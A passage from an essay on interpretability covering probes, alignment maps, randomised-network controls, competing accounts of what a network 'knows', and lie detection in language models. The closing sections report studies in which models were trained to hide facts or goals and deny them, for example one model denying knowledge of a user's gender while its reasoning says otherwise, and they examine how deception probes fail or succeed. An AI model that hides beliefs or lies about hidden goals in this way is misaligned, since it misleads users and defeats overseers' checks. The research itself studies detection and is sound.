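Another reply is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. The Pythia results support this, since simpler maps began to work as the model learned the task, and that change is a fact about the model. But it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be, and researchers never settled the same question about probes. The 2025 study leans towards linear maps in this case because their accuracy tracked the model's, but it acknowledges that it cannot justify this intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

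The problem also affects benchmarks. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition to locate variables in language models. When the variable was a city's country, methods with nonlinear components raised average accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B from 58% to 70%. The organisers count this as progress, but add that more controls are needed to show that the variable is in the model rather than learned by the map.

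One such control is to repeat the whole analysis on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. If B is the number of randomised networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 19 randomised networks, the lowest possible p is 0.05. If all of them reach 100%, as the random Pythia models did with familiar names, p is 1 and the trained model's perfect score is no evidence. With new names, the trained model would outscore the random ones. The test takes little compute and researchers should run it routinely, but it compares networks, not algorithms. A network built to use one of two logical rules could outscore every random network and still align equally well with the other rule. A parasitic variable could also pass, because training creates the directions that steer the output.

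Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any translation, because the translation lets someone control the network, but they deny that every such claim explains much. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody used to find the map. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, for example when a price comparison switched to Turkish lira.

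The experiment with new names supports this view, since it exposed the map for the random model without ruling out nonlinear maps for the trained one. How much such a test can expose depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training data. In the experiment with the two logical rules, the nonlinear maps aligned with the wrong rule on held-out examples because those examples came from the same distribution as the training data. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system, the task and the purpose of the explanation.

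## Whose limits should ground a claim that a network knows something

Whether a fact counts as present in a state depends on the decoder, and the results of causal tests similarly depend on the alignment map. A claim that a network knows a fact therefore needs to specify an observer, whose limits determine which differences between states matter. This could be an observer with no limits, a limited observer outside the network, or the network's own later layers. Another option is to allow all three and state which one each claim uses.

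### An observer without limits

Exact-state knowledge and mutual information assume an observer that can use any difference between states. Nobody has to choose a decoder, so two researchers who agree on the run space and the local state will agree on what the network knows, and their answer won't change when someone invents a better probe.

Only the failure of an observer with unlimited computation proves that a network does not know a fact. If the same state occurs in one run where the fact is true and another where it is false, no probe or later layer can tell from that state whether the fact is true. For example, in a model that predicts the next token, a state halfway through the prompt cannot determine what comes later unless the first half already does.

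Success is much less informative than failure, because injectivity means that even an untrained transformer counts as knowing everything its prompt determines. When people ask what a network knows, they usually want to know whether anything can use the information. A defender of this view can reply that this is a separate question and that the network has all the information either way.

### What a system makes easier to predict

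In the blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt bases knowledge on effort, using an example credited to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The example compares a prime of the form 2ᵏ − 1 with "the next prime after 2ᵏ − 1". Both descriptions pick out exactly one number. The formula gives the digits directly, while the other description requires a search, and no known method is guaranteed to finish it in polynomial time. Hewitt's intuition is that we know the prime given by the formula but not the one we would have to search for. The difference disappears if we replace "next prime" with "next even number", which takes almost no work to find.

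The search is often short in practice, since primes near 2ᵏ are about 0.7k apart on average. For k = 127, the average gap is about 88, and a computer can find the next prime almost instantly. So even in this example, what someone knows depends on the size of the problem and the computing tools they have.

Hewitt then imagines three boxes that each take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. Deciding whether some choice of values makes the formula true is a problem known as 3SAT, and no known algorithm solves it efficiently for every formula.

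- The gold box prints values that make the formula true, as 0s and 1s, whenever such values exist.
- The unk box prints the same answers using the words "blep" and "fren". A coin toss, made when someone built the box, decided which word means 1.
- The id box prints a different integer for each formula, with no other structure.

Hewitt thinks that the gold and unk boxes have knowledge of 3SAT and the id box does not. The unk box's output only needs translating, which anyone who has the formula can do without labelled examples by trying both readings. The id box leaves the whole problem unsolved. An unlimited observer could still work out the answer from its integer alone, because the integer determines the formula and the formula determines the answer.

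In the example with two inputs, the state ab is like the gold box for the question of whether a equals b. If the researcher doesn't know whether the state is ab or −ab, it is like the unk box, and one labelled example would be enough to determine the sign. An arbitrary code number for each pair (a, b) is like the id box.

Hewitt sums up the view as "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". Easier here means easier than from the input or another baseline, so a network gets no credit for copying its input. Hewitt accepts that a book would know things in this sense. Untrained networks can too, since Alain and Bengio's random layers made handwritten digits easier for a linear probe to recognise.

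One objection is that a network would come to know more whenever researchers invented a better decoder. Hewitt offers two replies. We could accept this result, because on this view knowledge depends on who is trying to extract it. Or we could say the better decoder was possible all along, so each successful extraction gives a lower bound on what the network knows.

The lower-bound reply works for claims about what decoders can extract from a state, but not for claims about what the network makes easier to extract, because a better decoder may also extract more from the input. Linear probes get 0 bits about whether a equals b from the input (a, b) and 1 bit from the state ab, a gain of 1 bit. Probes with one hidden layer get 1 bit from each, so the gain is 0, and by Hewitt's definition the network knows less when measured with the better decoder. With an unlimited decoder, the data processing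 inequality means the gain can never be positive. The lower-bound reply therefore needs a fixed family of decoders when comparing the state with the input.

Hewitt also doesn't require the network to use what it makes easier to predict. People adapt networks such as BERT to many tasks and build their states into larger systems, often without using the original network's predictions. Measuring how easily information can be extracted from those states is useful to them, but it doesn't help explain why the original network gave a particular answer.

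### What the network can act on

We often attribute knowledge to explain behaviour. Someone who knows that a shop is closed doesn't walk there to buy bread. If a fact in a network's state cannot affect any output, it cannot explain any output. This is the best argument for using the network's own later layers as the observer. Hu and colleagues cite a similar case from human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. The limits of the later layers also do not change when probes improve.

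*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) counts a system's use of information as part of what it takes to represent a property. The system's states must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and a state must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

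A researcher can test whether a network uses information about a property by making its state less informative about that property, leaving other properties nearly unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses the subject's number, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also be worse for the task, but it would not be evidence that the model uses number.

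To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the state instead. In one of Harding's imagined cases, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its state wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the state to represent a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

These tests still need outside decoders, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a property. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Linear and small probes are plausible choices, but Harding treats both restrictions as open to revision. If the later layers read the property in a way that none of the chosen probes can, the intervention may miss the property, and we may wrongly conclude that the network does not use it.

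Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a representation to count as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned.
- Coherence: it treats rephrased statements alike and gives consistent results for "A", "not A" and "A and B".
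- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across subjects, for example for both cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way that beliefs guide action, to determine its output.

None of these is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on statements of common facts. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe can easily be coherent without tracking truth, because a property such as "most Westerners believe this" may follow much the same logical pattern as truth. To illustrate use, they describe a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If shifting its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model uses the belief.

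Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be useful to researchers. A state that works like a belief inside the model would not meet their standard if we could not easily interpret or measure it. They accept that what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. This makes sense if the aim is to measure beliefs, but it raises the objection to Hewitt again, because a model could gain a belief just because researchers improve their tools.

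Another way to test for use is to look only at outputs. On the interpretationist view in philosophy, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test this kind of prediction without deciding whether the view is right. They asked models for 16 kinds of response to each of 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they inferred one number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

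logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and α and β depend on the question. They inferred z from the model's probability judgements and used it to predict its decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. This is good evidence that something like a single belief guides many of their outputs. But because z comes from the outputs, the method would miss a fact that a model consistently hides.

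### Use depends on the prompt

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate sentences about buying a baguette into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information. Someone who saw only the direct question and its answer might conclude that the model did not know.

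A natural response is to count a fact as known if the later layers would use it on some prompt in a stated range. In a model that predicts the next token, the states for the early part of a prompt don't depend on what follows, so a researcher can keep them fixed and vary only the question that comes after. The range needs limits, because a detailed enough instruction could make a capable model work out almost anything from the earlier text. The choice of prompts therefore matters as much as the choice of V does for a probe.

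*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task and so make claims about representation less general, although it accepts the restriction for Harding's practical purposes. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular domain. The objection about tasks is serious for general-purpose models, since almost every prompt can set a new task.

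Even a wide range of prompts may not reveal everything a network knows. A person can memorise a phone number and never have a reason to call it. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) argues against defining knowledge entirely by its effects on action. Requiring only that a network could use a fact partly answers this objection, but any such claim must specify which changes to the prompt or the network are allowed.

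### Five cases

The different views are easiest to compare on variations of the example with two inputs. The fact is again whether a equals b.

- Decodable but unused: the state is (a, b, ab), and the later layers output only a.
- Used but hard to decode: the state is (c, abc), where c is another random input, +1 or −1. The later layers multiply the two numbers to get ab and answer correctly.
- Plain copy: the state is (a, b), and the later layers compute ab and answer correctly.
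- Used after fine-tuning: the state is (a, b, ab), and the later layers output only a until further training makes them answer whether a equals b.
- Scrambled: the state contains the answer in encrypted form, and the key is in the weights of the later layers, which decrypt it.

| Case | Unlimited observer | Linear probe, compared with the input | Later layers | Claim that names the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
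| Decodable but unused | Knows | Knows | Does not know | A linear probe can read the fact, but the network does not use it |
| Used but hard to decode | Knows | Does not know | Knows | The network uses the fact, but a linear probe cannot read it |
| Plain copy | Knows | Does not know | Knows | The later layers can compute the fact from this state |
| Used after fine-tuning | Knows | Knows | Knows only afterwards | A linear probe can read the fact, but only the fine-tuned network uses it |
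| Scrambled | Knows | Does not know | Knows | The later layers can read the fact, but no efficient decoder without the key can |

The linear probe and the later layers agree only after fine-tuning. With linear probes as stand-ins, the fact also meets Harding's criteria for representation only after fine-tuning, because those criteria require both a successful probe and use by the network.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of information that linear probes can miss. It studied whether vision transformers encode which features belong to the same object. An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, so a list of features cannot tell them apart. The token that summarises the whole image contained less than half of the information about which features belong together,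 mostly in a form that required multiplying pairs of numbers, which a linear probe cannot do. An attention probe recovered almost all of this information from the tokens for parts of the image. These probes do not show whether the networks use it.

Crediting the earlier layers with computing the fact in the plain copy would be the readout fallacy. In the state (a, b, ab), a researcher can meet Harding's requirement to leave other properties unchanged by changing ab alone. In (a, b), it is hard to change whether the inputs match without also changing what probes read about a or b. Harding suggests that in such cases it may be indeterminate which property the state represents.

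Hewitt's reason for disregarding whether the network uses the information is most convincing for fine-tuning, because the state is the same before and after training. However, with enough training, the later layers could learn to compute the fact from a mere copy of the input. A claim about what a network could use after fine-tuning should therefore specify which layers may change and how much data they may learn from.

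The scrambled case, where the network's states hold the fact in encrypted form and its later layers decrypt it, is the hardest for outside observers. If the encryption is secure, labelled states would not help an efficient decoder recover the fact. But a researcher with the network's weights also has the key and can use a copy of the later layers as the decoder. The network may therefore use the fact even if every probe in a study fails to find it.

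Naming the observer removes most of the disagreement, because the verdicts in each row describe different abilities and can all be true. But claims can then become trivial, since some decoder can read almost any fact that the input determines, so the choice of observer needs a reason. If the concern is that a network's states might leak private data, the relevant observer is a realistic attacker, whether or not the network uses the data. If the aim is to explain an answer the network gave, the relevant observer is the network's own later layers. Saying without qualification that a network knows something usually suggests a claim about those layers, so a probe's success is not enough to support it.

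### When a model asserts what it knows to be false

Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowing falsehood" for any statement the model believes is false, even if it is true. Both definitions require a statement as well as a belief, and a model can produce a false sentence without asserting it.

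Moore's paradox shows the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" could be true, but it is absurd to assert, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 language models whether such sentences made sense. With reasoning turned on, reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence. The models thus distinguish asserting from reading aloud in other speakers, but this does not establish when their own outputs are assertions. A model playing a character, for example, may produce false sentences without asserting them.

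Belief is harder to establish, because a model fine-tuned to write that the sky is green may come to believe it or may learn the response as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief:

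- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a result from a tool the model has used.
- The model very probably states it once a minimal change to the prompt removes the pressure to say the opposite.
- The model did well in training that required it to learn the fact.

These grounds do not all support the same claim. A tool result in the prompt makes a fact available, but the model may overlook it. An honest answer given without pressure is evidence that the model's later layers can use the fact, but only on that slightly different prompt. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know, in the context where it lies, that it is lying, while some earlier work counted a contrary belief in any context.

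A successful decoder can show that the truth was available when the model gave a false answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes often recover whether a statement is true even when the model outputs something false. However, a probe trained to detect deception may be relying on a feature other than deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists probes that had picked up on negation, text probability, scenario type or writing style. Some gave reversed results when the relationship between that feature and the label changed.

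As a control, *Rift* (2026) proposes comparing a model that hides a truth it has learned with a "naive liar", a model fine-tuned to give the same wrong answers without any honest training. A decoder that separates the two must be detecting more than wrong answers, but it could be detecting some other effect of their different training.

The timing of the measurement matters too. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that asking a model about the secret word it is supposed to have in mind in a guessing game establishes only what the model favours when asked. It may not have chosen a word before then. Smolin and Wilder also found that models' beliefs changed as they reasoned, so a belief at the end of a chain of thought may not have been there at the start.

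A decoder's failure to detect something does not show that the model is ignorant of it. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide facts or habits that they discussed openly in their reasoning. Three detectors that used internal states or output probabilities had reached median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when researchers prompted the original models to lie. On the 13 trained models, the medians fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. Yet one of these models, which denied knowing the user's gender, had written "I do know the user is female" in its reasoning.

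Hollinsworth and colleagues later had much more success in the same setting. They trained larger probes, which read many tokens and layers, on about 153,000 transcripts, mostly of simpler cases where the context showed whether a statement was false. These probes could distinguish a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. With the reasoning removed, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The text was the same, so the evidence must have come from the models' states. The earlier failures therefore reflected the detectors' limits and were not evidence that the models lacked the knowledge.

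Even these results may not extend to every kind of lie. As Cooney and colleagues point out, showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that some other method can identify. For the 13 models, that method was reading their reasoning, and a detector that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. A model that never wrote down its hidden beliefs would have failed this check, so the tests don't measure how well any of the detectors would work on such a model.
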